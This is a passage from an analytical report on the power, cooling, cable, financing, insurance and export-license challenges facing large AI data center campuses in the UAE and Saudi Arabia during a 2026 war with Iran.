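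| Project | Type | Output | Latest known stage | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masdar's round-the-clock project | Solar with batteries | 1 GW, day and night | Construction began in October 2025 | 2027 | Alexander; MEES |
| Al Dhafra | Open-cycle gas | 1 GW | Financed in December 2025 | 2027 | MEES |
| Taweelah C | Combined-cycle gas | 2.6 GW | Financed in November 2026 | 2029 | Enerdata; MEES |
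| Ajman | Combined-cycle gas | 2.6 GW | Turbines reserved in September 2026 | — | MEED |

Neither of the two power plants meant for data centers is due before 2027, so Khazna's first 200 MW has to run on the existing grid. That should be easy for a country with 44.4 GW of gas-fired capacity. If both plants open on time, they could supply the first gigawatt, including its cooling. The other 4 GW has no dedicated power plant.

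### What 5 GW would add to the grid

At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, The National, 2026). Government figures support this estimate, with the country consuming 174.5 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to *UAE Renewable Energy Capacity Surges 63-Fold to 8.2 GW in a Decade* (Energetica India, 2026).

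5 GW × 8,760 hours = 43.8 TWh

43.8 TWh ÷ 174.5 TWh ≈ 25%

That leaves out cooling if the 5 GW refers only to the servers. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) adds 18% for cooling and other overheads, which brings the total to 5.9 GW and 51.7 TWh a year, or about 30% of consumption. But servers don't run at full load all year. At 70% of that load, the campus would use 36 TWh, or 21% of consumption.

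The peak is harder to meet than the yearly total. Gas plants produced about 127 TWh in 2025, a third of what 44.4 GW of capacity could produce if it ran constantly. The UAE has plenty of idle plants in January but far fewer on an August evening, when air conditioning demand is high, solar output is fading and heat reduces the output of gas turbines. Ewec, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's electricity, had a peak load of 16.4 GW in 2022 and expected 21.6 GW by 2029, according to MEES. The full campus would add more than that 5.2 GW increase.

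Ewec has since raised its forecast for electricity demand, which it now expects to grow by 70% between 2026 and 2033, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi expects 45% emissions cut as electricity demand rises* (2026). Abu Dhabi has earmarked almost $82 billion over ten years to expand its grid and make it greener, according to Warner's *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future* (2026). That money will have to serve the grid's other users as well as the campus.

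Solar power alone won't meet the campus's demand. Supplying 5.9 GW the way Masdar plans to supply 1 GW would take about 31 GW of panels and 112 GWh of batteries. The whole country had 8.2 GW of renewable capacity in 2025. At 10 square kilometers per gigawatt, the panels would cover some 300 square kilometers, about twelve times the area of the campus. The energy minister expects clean capacity, including nuclear, to exceed 22 GW by 2031, about 8 GW more than in 2025 (Rahman, 2025, *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031*). If all of that increase is solar, it will generate around 18 TWh a year, just over a third of what the campus could use. Gas would have to supply most of the rest.

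Independent forecasts of growth are much lower. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, estimated in March 2026 that UAE data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025 and would use just over 6 TWh by 2030, according to Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. The increase equals a constant load of about 350 MW, which is enough for Khazna's first two buildings and little else. The first gigawatt alone would use 8.8 TWh a year at full load. IT Business Net suggests the forecast covers ordinary rented server space and leaves out AI campuses. If the forecast does include them, Wood Mackenzie doesn't expect Stargate UAE to be fully running by 2030. Hundt and colleagues say faster growth might require more gas turbines.

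### What the war did to the gas supply

Iranian strikes on Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas export center, halted production of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid for shipping. European gas prices rose to a four-year high, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Alexander reported in the spring that a fifth of Qatar's LNG capacity would take at least three years to repair.

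This matters in Abu Dhabi because the UAE imports Qatari gas. The Dolphin pipeline carries about 20 billion cubic meters a year under the Gulf from Ras Laffan, mostly to the UAE. Efficient gas plants would need about 9 billion cubic meters a year to power the whole campus. The pipeline doesn't pass through the Strait of Hormuz, so the strait's closure doesn't block it. A halt in liquefaction doesn't stop the flow by itself either, because pipeline gas doesn't need liquefying. But Dolphin's processing plant is in the same industrial city that Iran struck, and a hit on that plant could deprive the UAE of more electricity than a hit on one of its own power plants. An assessment of the campus would need to cover how much gas is arriving through Dolphin and what the UAE would burn if it stopped.

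The war may also have made some gas cheaper to use at home. A government that burns its gas normally gives up what it could have earned by exporting it, but if tankers can't leave, it gives up very little. Abu Dhabi's LNG plant on Das Island, which is inside the strait, can export about 8 billion cubic meters a year, nearly enough to run the campus. While Abu Dhabi can't export that gas, using it to power computing is one of the few ways to earn money from it.

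Some gas comes out of the ground with oil, so a country that cuts oil production because it can't export the oil also gets less gas. But the UAE pumps some of its gas back into oil fields to raise output, and idle fields need less of it. The saving goes to the state, and the tenant benefits only if the state passes it on. The saving also lasts only until the strait reopens, and a gas plant with a contract of more than 20 years has to be worthwhile after that too.

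The Next Web argues the opposite, that cheap power is no longer guaranteed even in energy-rich states. It cites a 30% rise in UAE "gas prices" for consumers in April. That may well mean petrol, in which case the rise is weak evidence about the cost of electricity.

Attacks on power stations are a greater danger than fuel prices. Soliman argues that the Gulf's energy advantage survives, but concedes that it might not if Iranian strikes disrupted power generation for some time. That had not happened when he wrote in May. Iran retaliated for the Darkhovin strike in July against Amazon rather than a Gulf power station. This is somewhat reassuring, but the debris fire at Habshan showed that the fuel supply is vulnerable to attack.

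Heavy equipment is hard to ship to the UAE because the main ports of Abu Dhabi and Dubai are inside the Strait of Hormuz. Chips can come by air, but a large transformer can weigh 200 tons or more. Trucks can haul equipment from Fujairah and Khor Fakkan, the UAE's ports on the other side of the strait, but this is slow and costs more. *Energy demand accelerating despite Iran war, Mitsubishi Power chief says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Mitsubishi Power, which sells turbines, has seen more demand and signed more contracts since the war began. Those orders don't show whether deliveries are arriving on time. The 2027 dates for Al Dhafra and Masdar's project were both set before the war, so a delay at either would be an early sign of trouble.

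### Cooling and water

Existing data centers in the region draw about 1.8 watts in total for every watt their servers use, compared with 1.54 worldwide, according to Alexander. The design figure for new sites in the UAE is 1.18. For 5 GW of servers, the difference between 1.8 and 1.18 is 3.1 GW, more than the output of Taweelah C. A tenant should ask for the figure measured in August, because a design figure is usually an annual average.

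Builders can save electricity by using more water. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling 5 GW of servers entirely by evaporation would take around 180,000 cubic meters a day, as much as 360,000 people using 500 liters each. Sealed systems that blow air over radiators need almost no water, but they use more electricity and work least well on the hottest days. Liquid cooling, which brings coolant close to the chips, can cut the power used for cooling by about 40%, according to Alexander, though the data center must still release the heat outside.

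Gulf cities get most of their drinking water from desalination. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, desalinating 180,000 cubic meters a day takes only about 26 MW, which is trivial next to 5 GW. But the campus would then depend on a desalination plant as well as on power stations, and many Gulf desalination plants stand beside power stations, so one attack could cut off both water and electricity. A sealed cooling system is probably the better choice in a war, even though its electricity bill is higher.

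Singapore is also hot and has become a data center hub, so heat alone doesn't rule the Gulf out. But the Gulf states are adding a huge constant load to power systems that MEES describes as some of the most heat-stressed in the world, and each country will mostly have to handle that load within its own grid.

### Cables and distance

The Gulf states can sell computing abroad only while the undersea cables work. Fiber-optic cables carry about 99% of internet traffic, and those that pass the Gulf carry about a fifth of the world's data, according to Alexander. The routes to Africa and Asia go through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, and CSIS considers both vulnerable. In February 2024 the anchor of the Rubymar, a cargo ship that the Houthis had sunk, accidentally cut three cables in the Red Sea. A repair ship must stay still over the break for days, which few owners will allow in a war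 zone.

New routes have also stalled. The war held up 2Africa, a very large cable led by Meta, after the Houthi threat had already stopped work on its Red Sea section. Land routes could help, and Alexander describes two projects from February 2026, worth $1.5 billion together. One would improve Syria's links to its neighbors. The other would run under the Gulf from the UAE to Iraq and then overland to Turkey, avoiding the Red Sea but leaving the undersea stretch within easy reach of Iran. The UAE also has cable landings at Fujairah, so traffic to India doesn't have to pass through Hormuz.

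Data centers that train models don't need to be near users, since users aren't waiting for each step. Soliman expects the Gulf's advantage to come from running finished models for people nearby. He puts the round-trip delay to South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast, and calls this the difference between a service that feels instant and one that doesn't.

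That is true of live translation, video games and remote control of vehicles. Delay matters much less for most of what people do with AI. A chatbot that takes five seconds to write an answer would finish about 3% sooner, and an AI agent that works on a program for three hours wouldn't finish noticeably sooner. Such work can run in the Gulf for customers anywhere, but it can also run elsewhere, such as in Texas. A smaller share of AI work needs a Gulf location, and its users would notice a cut cable immediately.

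### Why Saudi Arabia's case is different

Saudi Arabia also has a coast on the Red Sea, where data centers are farther from Iran and ships can deliver equipment without entering the Gulf. Alexander expects more interest in Red Sea sites such as Oxagon. Saudi oil exports are also safer. Alexander estimates that the closure of Hormuz blocked about a third of Saudi crude exports, compared with all of Kuwait's.

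Saudi Arabia doesn't depend on Qatari gas, and it generates more than twice as much electricity as the UAE. Even at full load, Humain's planned 6 GW would use less than 14% of national generation. The country still burns a lot of oil for electricity. It wants to export that oil instead, as the IEA's *Electricity demand is surging across the Middle East and North Africa* explains. For now, though, it has a reason to keep burning oil that can't leave the Gulf coast.

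For the longer term, Saudi Arabia is buying batteries. It opened a tender for 8 GWh in November 2024 and launched another 12 GWh of projects in April 2026, during the war, according to Hundt and colleagues. The total is slightly more than the storage Masdar is building. These batteries run for four hours at full power, long enough to carry solar power into the evening but not through the night, and they serve the whole grid. Oxagon is supposed to run entirely on renewable energy, so it will need either much more storage or power from the grid after dark.

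Equipment shipped from Asia to the Red Sea normally passes Yemen, as do the cables, and shipping it around Africa instead adds weeks. Moving data centers from the Gulf coast to the Red Sea therefore reduces the threat from Iran but leaves Saudi Arabia more exposed to the Houthis.

### Whether the advantages survive an attack

Soliman and Alexander both conclude that the Gulf keeps its main advantages. Soliman says these are capital, energy and geography, and that Iran's strikes changed none of them. He compares the Gulf with Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under decades of Chinese threats. Alexander finished most of his paper just before the war, then added a section on the war. He found that Gulf leaders were still committed and that no Gulf state had announced that it was canceling a domestic AI project.

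The comparison with Taiwan is weak, because nobody has bombed Taiwan's chip factories. By 6 May, 150 Iranian missiles and 253 drones had got through the Gulf's defenses, according to figures Soliman himself cites. CSIS asks how a company's board could justify a ten-year commitment under such a threat. Tom's Hardware similarly objects that data center customers pay for certainty. Mayank Maheshwari of Morgan Stanley told the publication that hyperscalers could divert projects to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia.

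Cheaper energy can make up for some risk, but not much. A gigawatt of capacity in the Gulf saves $1.2 billion a year compared with Europe, or 4% of its $30 billion cost. That saving is gone if the war raises the yearly chance of losing the whole site by more than 4 percentage points. The Gulf has no energy saving over the United States, so there it has to make up for the risk with speed. The energy supply also adds to the risk, because walls and interceptors around a campus don't protect the power lines, substations and gas plants that feed it, and losing power would make even an undamaged site useless to its customers.

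Soliman and Alexander are right that the Gulf still has the energy. Alexander acknowledges that whether foreign companies will come for it depends on how the war ends. He thought confidence could return quickly after a credible agreement, but the damage could last if the United States or Israel seemed likely to keep bombing Iran periodically. There was still no agreement in early December.

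## Who pays and who bears the loss

Before the war, the developer of a Gulf data center could buy up to $3 billion of insurance against war damage for a single property. By the start of April, the maximum was probably about $100 million, according to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Hoffman (2026), *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. The prewar limit was enough to cover a whole 100 MW site with its chips, but the April limit would have left the site's owners and lenders with about 97% of the war risk.

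### How a project is financed

Developers usually set up a separate company for each large project to own the site and borrow against it. If the project fails, the lenders can take the site but normally can't claim the developer's other property. Bankers call this project finance.

Equity is the money that owners put into a project. Owners keep whatever is left after repaying lenders, so they gain the most if the project succeeds and lose first if it fails. In the Gulf, state funds and state companies provide much of the equity, and outside investors can buy a share.

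Banks lend for the building mainly on the basis of a customer's contract. If a tenant has agreed to a 15-year lease, the rent can cover the loan repayments, so the bank studies the tenant as closely as the building. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that Humain's 84 MW expansion with Nvidia includes 50 MW for an unnamed US customer. A contract like that could support a loan, but a bank would want to know who the customer is and whether it can leave after an attack.

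A chip loan is secured by the chips. The loan has to be short because chips lose value within a few years. The lender can seize the chips if the borrower stops paying, though US export rules limit who could buy chips already in the Gulf.

Nebius, the Dutch cloud company which has a preliminary agreement with Humain at Oxagon, provides one example of borrowing costs outside the war zone. Ad Valorem's *Frontier Gigawatt Buildout* (2026), an investor's blog post that cites Reuters, reports that Nebius agreed a one-year secured loan of $3.5 billion from Citigroup in October at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate. The margin rises by a quarter of a point every 90 days, up to a limit, which gives Nebius a reason to refinance quickly. Lenders would presumably charge more for a site within range of Iran.

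The following example uses invented shares to show who would lose what at a $3 billion site, with $1 billion in buildings and $2 billion in chips. In the last column, the site is undamaged but has no customers, and the lenders sell everything for half its original cost.

| Source of money | Amount | Loss if the site is destroyed without insurance | Loss if the site stands idle |
|---|---|---|---|
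| State equity | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |
| Outside investors' equity | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Loan for the buildings | $700 million | $700 million | $200 million |
| Loan for the chips | $1,400 million | $1,400 million | $400 million |
| Total | $3,000 million | $3,000 million | $1,500 million |

The owners lose everything whether the data center sits empty or is destroyed, but the lenders lose much more if it is destroyed. A bank can therefore accept the risk of an empty data center and still refuse to lend in a war.

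Customer contracts and government guarantees can change these results. A customer that has agreed to pay whether or not it uses the servers bears much of the cost of an idle site. A government that guarantees the loans takes over the lenders' losses, so in this example the state would lose $2.7 billion if a missile destroyed the site, though it had invested only $600 million. Announcements rarely mention guarantees, so investors should ask about them.

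### Saudi Arabia's money

The Public Investment Fund, which has about $900 billion, has paid for most of Humain's growth. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the fund now wants its companies to "reduce their draw on the sovereign", meaning take less money from the state. Davis doesn't work for the fund, but Humain's behavior is consistent with his account.

In September, Humain hoped to raise $2.5 billion for a data center fund, according to a Bloomberg account carried by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah in *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). The fund would combine debt and equity and help pay for 250 MW of capacity that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company. The capacity could eventually reach 1 GW.

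$2.5 billion ÷ 250 MW = $10 million per MW

That is also the price per megawatt in Humain's Al-Saad tender, which doesn't include chips, so the fund looks big enough to cover only the buildings. At Stargate UAE's price, chips for 250 MW would cost about another $5 billion, which Humain or its tenants would have to pay.

BSF Capital, a Saudi investment bank, would run the fund and could approach investors only after the market regulator approved it. People familiar with the plan expected approval to take two to three months. If BSF Capital applied in early September, it should have had an answer by early December. No launch appears to have been announced by 7 December.

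Humain also wants to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and by September 2026 he was assembling a team to prepare the listing. It would raise money that Humain never has to repay and give outsiders audited accounts to check its revenue. Davis worries about the timing because Humain would still be in the middle of construction in 2029, with most of its spending to come. Investors would be paying for data halls that haven't been built, in a region that may still be under attack.

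The largest sum Humain has secured this year comes from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets, in exchange for 49% of Humain, as Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The Public Investment Fund keeps the other 51%. Aramco and the fund announced the closing in a joint statement on 1 November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). They had signed only a non-binding term sheet in October 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's report on the closing (2026), and completed the deal during eight months of war.

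This is good evidence that the kingdom still wants Humain to grow, but not that Humain can attract private money, because the Saudi state owns the great majority of Aramco. The government also relies on Aramco's dividends to fund its budget, so cash that goes to Humain leaves less for the treasury.

The loans that Humain signed on 8 November also come from the state. The economy minister chairs the lender, the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra). According to Nexithon Technologies' company blog post *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293.3 million is for chips that draw about 25 MW, and up to $373.3 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW.

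Chips: $293.3 million ÷ 25 MW ≈ $11.7 million per MW

Grid: $373.3 million ÷ 1,000 MW ≈ $0.4 million per MW

Humain has financed infrastructure for a gigawatt of capacity, but its loan for chips covers only 2.5% of that capacity. The loan may not cover the full price of those chips either, since Stargate UAE's costs imply around $20 million per megawatt. Borrowing the same amount per megawatt to buy chips for the whole gigawatt would require nearly $12 billion in loans.

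Nexithon Technologies interprets the split as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips, which is plausible when a full grid connection takes more than two years. But a company unsure of its customers would also build the grid connection first, because a substation keeps most of its value while unused, unlike a chip. Either way, the loans make 25 MW of computing likely and leave the rest of the gigawatt without chips.

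Infra and Humain had agreed in January on a framework for up to $1.2 billion and 250 MW, according to Arab News. The November loans make up more than half of that money, but the chip loan covers only a tenth of the capacity.

Humain raised its 2030 target from 1.9 GW in September to 3 GW in November. Aramco's contribution may account for some of the increase. At $30 billion per gigawatt, 3 GW would cost $90 billion, and Aramco's cash and Infra's loans together come to less than 4% of that. Tenants may bring their own chips, but the buildings alone would cost about $30 billion.

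### Abu Dhabi's money

MGX's $49 billion fund is far larger than anything Humain has raised, and would pay for about 1.6 GW at Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt. But MGX raised the money for AI deals in general, and it is also a founding partner in the American Stargate project, as CSIS notes. The fundraising shows that investors trust Abu Dhabi to choose AI investments, though they may be much less willing to own a data center near Al Dhafra Air Base.

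G42 has also sought outside money. In early September, Bloomberg reported that the company had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars. Hancock adds that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to US companies, which could also help G42 keep its access to chips. Those talks were preliminary. Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, backs G42, so the company may want an American owner more than it needs the cash. A sale would move part of any future loss from Abu Dhabi to American shareholders.

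The partners in Stargate UAE don't appear to have published who is paying for what. Who owns the chips matters most, because they are probably about two-thirds of the cost. If the American partners own them, a strike that destroyed the site would cost American companies more than Abu Dhabi. If G42 buys the chips and rents them out, the UAE would bear nearly the whole loss.

### Gulf stakes in American AI companies

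State-backed Gulf investors also own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. AI companies often need new money, and they may ask a fund that bought shares in one round to buy more in the next. An executive who wants to cancel a project in Abu Dhabi has to consider whether Abu Dhabi's funds will still invest afterwards.

Humain plans a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, possibly by the end of 2026. Amin told reporters that the fund would invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. The offer could attract young companies, but some of Humain's future customers may then be paying Humain with money it invested in them. A lender should therefore treat their contracts as weaker security than a contract with Microsoft.

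Gulf funds' pressure on the American companies they invest in has limits, because a shareholder profits wherever the company does well. If OpenAI decides that Texas is safer and cheaper, a Gulf fund that forces it to build in Abu Dhabi damages its own investment. The funds' shareholdings probably make American companies slower to leave the Gulf, but they seem less likely to make a company put its most valuable chips within range of Iranian drones.

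CSIS warns that Gulf governments could lose interest in American partnerships that expose them to attack. It estimates that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology investments by early 2026. CSIS expects them to seek more independence from Washington but doubts that they will redirect their technology investments.

### What the war did to state income

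The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the combined export capacity of Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait by an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day, according to CSIS. At the prewar price of about $72 a barrel, that capacity was worth roughly $480 million a day.

Higher prices made up for part of this. Brent crude, the international benchmark, peaked at nearly $120 and was still around $100 almost three months into the war, according to The Next Web. A country that can sell only two-thirds of its usual exports needs a price one and a half times as high to earn the same amount:

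$72 × 1.5 = $108

Saudi Arabia lost about a third of its crude exports, so it would have earned more than before the war at $120 a barrel and about 7% less at $100. CSIS's claim that higher prices "offered no consolation" to the Gulf states is right for Kuwait but too strong for Saudi Arabia.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some of their oil around the Strait of Hormuz by pipeline, while Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar have no other route, according to Insurance Business' *Iran conflict could leave shallow mark on Gulf reinsurers*. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also have the largest AI plans, and their ability to keep exporting a good deal of oil helps explain how they have kept spending. But the pipelines are targets too. An attack hit a Saudi oil pipeline in September, as Ghobari and Abdallah (2026) reported in *New Attacks in Hormuz and Saudi Test Nerves*.

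Early in the war, Goldman Sachs forecast that a prolonged conflict could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14% each, the UAE's by about 5% and Saudi Arabia's by about 3%. The UAE's economy produces somewhat over $500 billion a year, so a 5% loss would be more than $25 billion, nearly the price of the first gigawatt. The conflict has been prolonged, but the fighting since April has been much lighter than in the first weeks. Full-year growth figures won't be available until 2027, so the actual losses aren't yet known.

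Moody's lowered its outlook for Bahrain, meaning it may cut the country's credit rating, which would make borrowing more expensive. Bahrain was already the weakest borrower among the Gulf monarchies and has no AI campus on the scale of its neighbors', so its trouble is weak evidence about Abu Dhabi's credit. For a project that borrows $20 billion, each additional percentage point of interest costs $200 million a year.

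Saudi Arabia was reining in government spending by September, according to Hancock. Humain now competes for state money with air defense and repairs, as well as with the kingdom's other large projects. A sovereign wealth fund can cover a shortfall for years, but much of its wealth is in companies and buildings that it can't sell quickly, especially during a war.

### How war-risk insurance works

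An ordinary property policy covers fire and flood but usually excludes war. Policies that cover damage during construction and the cost of opening late usually exclude it too, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability* (2026). An owner who wants war cover has to buy it as an extra section of the policy or as a separate policy from specialist insurers, many of them in London.

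Even then, the policy may not pay for every loss. Claims for physical damage from a drone are the simplest. If a strike on a power station or a cable shuts down an undamaged data center, the owner still loses income, and Simmons & Simmons expects such claims to be more complicated. A tenant has a similar problem because it can lose its service and data but doesn't own the building. Both should check whether their policies cover damage to somebody else's property and whether they treat a cyberattack by a state as war.

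Insurers charge a yearly percentage of the amount they cover. Before the war, $100 million of cover in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year, Peiser told Hoffman. By April it cost $5 million.

$250,000 ÷ $100 million = 0.25%

$5 million ÷ $100 million = 5%

If every claim were for a total loss, a 5% premium would cover an insurer that expected to pay out less than once in 20 years. S&P Global Ratings put premiums for Gulf real estate even higher that month, at 6 to 8% of a property's value, up from well below 1%, according to Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

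No owner could have insured a one-gigawatt data center for its full $30 billion, but at an annual premium of 5%, that cover would have cost $1.5 billion a year. That is more than both the site's electricity bill of about $1 billion a year and the $1.2 billion a year it saves on electricity compared with Europe.

Insurers limit the cover they offer on each site because one attack could cost them the full amount. Each takes a small share, and brokers combine the shares. Marsh, another broker, puts the usual total for standalone terrorism cover at $1 billion to $4 billion per risk, depending on the location, according to Insurance Business' *Middle East conflict puts terrorism insurance accumulation risk in the spotlight*. Large data centers were outgrowing the available insurance even before they came under attack. In *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, S&P Global Ratings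 expects some to need cover for $10 billion to $30 billion during construction alone, compared with $5 billion to $10 billion for the largest bridges and tunnels.

Insurers also add up everything they cover in one area, since a single night of attacks could hit many of their customers. Reinsurance News reports that they have been much more willing to cover single locations for small amounts than large programs that span many locations. If Abu Dhabi spreads the campus over several sites as planned, the sites might therefore get more cover than one campus would if each had its own owner and policy, but G42 would probably struggle to insure them all together.

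The war has been very expensive for insurers. In September the reinsurance broker Marsh Re put Middle East losses above $2 billion, while the whole war, terrorism and political violence market collects about $2.5 billion in premiums each year. Middle East Insurance Review's *Middle East losses push WTPV market toward first unprofitable year since 9/11* (2026) forecasts that the market will lose money for the first time since the 2001 attacks. Peiser estimated in April that insurers still had $50 billion of active Middle East policies at the old, low prices. As those policies expire, policyholders have to pay the new rates or go without cover.

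Peiser's figures come from the week before the ceasefire, and no later quote for a Gulf data center seems to be public. Some evidence suggests that the market has loosened a little since then. Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion*, a review of the July renewals, found that rates were still rising and cover was still scarce in exposed places, but that new insurers were entering. *Pelagos posts 91.5% combined ratio as Middle East losses double in Q3* (Hines, 2026) reports that Pelagos, a Bermuda insurer, still made an underwriting profit in the third quarter even though its Middle East losses doubled. But the June memorandum had expired by September and fighting had resumed, which put new pressure on war-risk rates for ships, according to *Hormuz war-risk rates face fresh pressure as Iran-US clashes resume* (Rosanes, 2026). Peiser's April figures could now be too high or too low, so a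 developer who needs a current price has to ask a broker.

### What lenders require

A lack of war insurance can stop a project. Lenders generally require war cover for as long as the loan lasts, according to Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026). If the insurer cancels the policy or reduces it below the agreed amount, the borrower may be in breach of the loan agreement even if the building is undamaged. The borrower then has a limited time to find new cover, after which the lender may be able to demand full repayment.

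How quickly an insurer can withdraw war cover depends on the policy. Morgan Lewis warns that insurers can often cancel it with seven days' notice or less. But Moody's found, according to the Oman Observer, that political violence policies usually last a year and generally contain no cancellation clause. Morgan Lewis is writing largely about ships and leased assets, which may explain the difference. A data center is probably most likely to lose cover at the yearly renewal, but the owner would have to check the policy to be sure.

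If a borrower can't renew its insurance in full, the lender can accept whatever cover the market offers, probably for a higher interest rate, the owners can put in more of their own money so that the bank has less to lose, or the government can promise to pay for war damage. Governments have already helped ships in this way. The US International Development Finance Corporation and the insurer Chubb announced up to $40 billion of cover for voyages through Hormuz, according to Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, but that program doesn't cover buildings.

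For the large Gulf projects, the most likely solution is a state promise to cover losses, which may not need to be in writing. Abu Dhabi could hardly let a bank lose billions on the UAE's best-known AI project and then ask it to lend for the next one. The state would then be insuring these projects without collecting a premium. If several sites were hit as oil exports fell again, it would have to cover all the losses when it could least afford to.

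Shipping lines, energy companies and cargo owners are in a similar position. Carlton Wilde, quoted by the law firm Bracewell (2026), expects their economic losses from the war to be about ten times what insurers have set aside, with much of the difference falling on the companies themselves.

### Which investors stayed

Foreign investors responded in different ways. Gary Wojtaszek, chief executive of the developer Pure Data Centres, told CNBC that the company had paused its investment decisions in the Middle East, The Next Web reported in the spring. It isn't clear whether the pause has ended. Mark Richards, a partner at the law firm BCLP, saw decisions taking longer because of the threats. But Tara Davies of the American investment firm KKR called AI infrastructure "a game that lasts decades", and Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center venture in Qatar would go ahead.

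Announcing a pause or confirming a venture commits a company to little. A company can end a pause whenever it likes, and Brookfield can confirm its Qatar venture without spending most of the $20 billion for years. CSIS takes the venture as a sign that long-term state-backed investors aren't pulling out. That is fair, but Brookfield shares the risk with a Qatari state partner, and other developers may not have one.

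The difference between local and foreign investors that Jacopo Pichelli described to Bloomberg comes partly from who would help them if a project failed. A local investor often does other business with the government and can expect some help. A foreign fund has to explain the loss to its own investors, who could have put their money into a data center elsewhere, such as Ohio. Foreign buyers may still come in if the price is low enough. The unnamed private equity group in Fattah and colleagues' article hopes to buy Gulf data centers now and sell them for more later, so it is betting that the danger will pass.

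Sembcorp's wartime investment in the Taweelah C gas plant was safer than investing in a data center leased to a foreign AI company, because a state company buys the plant's electricity. The data center's owners have similar protection only if the state agrees to rent any halls left empty.

### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, and the war wasn't the only cause. The fall reduces what state funds could get for their AI shares, and it would lower the price of a Humain listing if it lasted until 2029. If it forces American companies to cut spending, they may start with their riskiest sites, which could include those in the Gulf. A ceasefire would make insurance cheaper but might not bring share prices back up. If Humain's fund attracts little money in early 2027, investors' doubts about AI could be as much to blame as the war.

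A shortage of money would probably show up slowly, as smaller chip orders and later opening dates. Humain's $2.5 billion fund is an early test. If it hasn't opened to investors by the end of March 2027, or if only Saudi state institutions invest, Humain will still depend on the state, even though it is supposed to be drawing on state money less. The best sign of recovery would be a foreign bank lending to one of the large campuses for ten years without a government guarantee.

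## Getting the chips and the customers

Winston Ma told Fattah and colleagues that the projects risked "empty servers" unless they had both clear support from US regulators and long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers. The UAE had most of the regulatory support by September, though part of it expires in April 2027. Firm commitments from customers are much harder to find in both countries.

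### How US export licenses work

An export license is the US government's permission to ship a controlled product to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licenses for AI chips. US rules cover Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them. The rules also cover later transfers within a country, so a company in Abu Dhabi can't get around them by buying from a reseller in Dubai.

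BIS sorts countries into groups, which help determine whether a shipment needs a license and which exceptions the exporter can use. Group A:5, mostly NATO members and other close allies, gets the best treatment. Group D:4 is for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. It included the UAE until July 2026 and still includes Saudi Arabia. China is in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo.

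The most advanced chips officially needed a license almost everywhere in the world. According to the July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), BIS enforced this requirement mainly for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated.

### What the UAE gave for access

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced US technology, according to The Straits Times. It may have broken with China well before that 2025 agreement. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) cites an International Institute for Strategic Studies report that dates the break to 2023, after Washington had scrutinized the UAE's attempts to balance between the US and China.

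The investment could cost far more. The White House announced in May 2025 that the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. If that applies to the whole campus, the matching capacity would cost about $150 billion at Stargate UAE's price:

5 GW × $30 billion per GW = $150 billion

Other investors can share that cost, and the Emirati investors would own data centers that earn money beyond Iran's reach. For Abu Dhabi, the American half of the bargain is therefore partly a hedge against the war.

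Fortune (2025) reported during the negotiations that the UAE might be able to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to US companies building there. At 2 kilowatts per chip, each year's imports would use 1 GW, including 200 MW for G42's share. The first approval for G42 was much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42 (2025) called the approval "a pivotal transition from planning to deployment". At 1.9 kilowatts per chip, G42's allotment would use about 67 MW, a third of the capacity of Khazna's first two buildings.

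### The A:5 change

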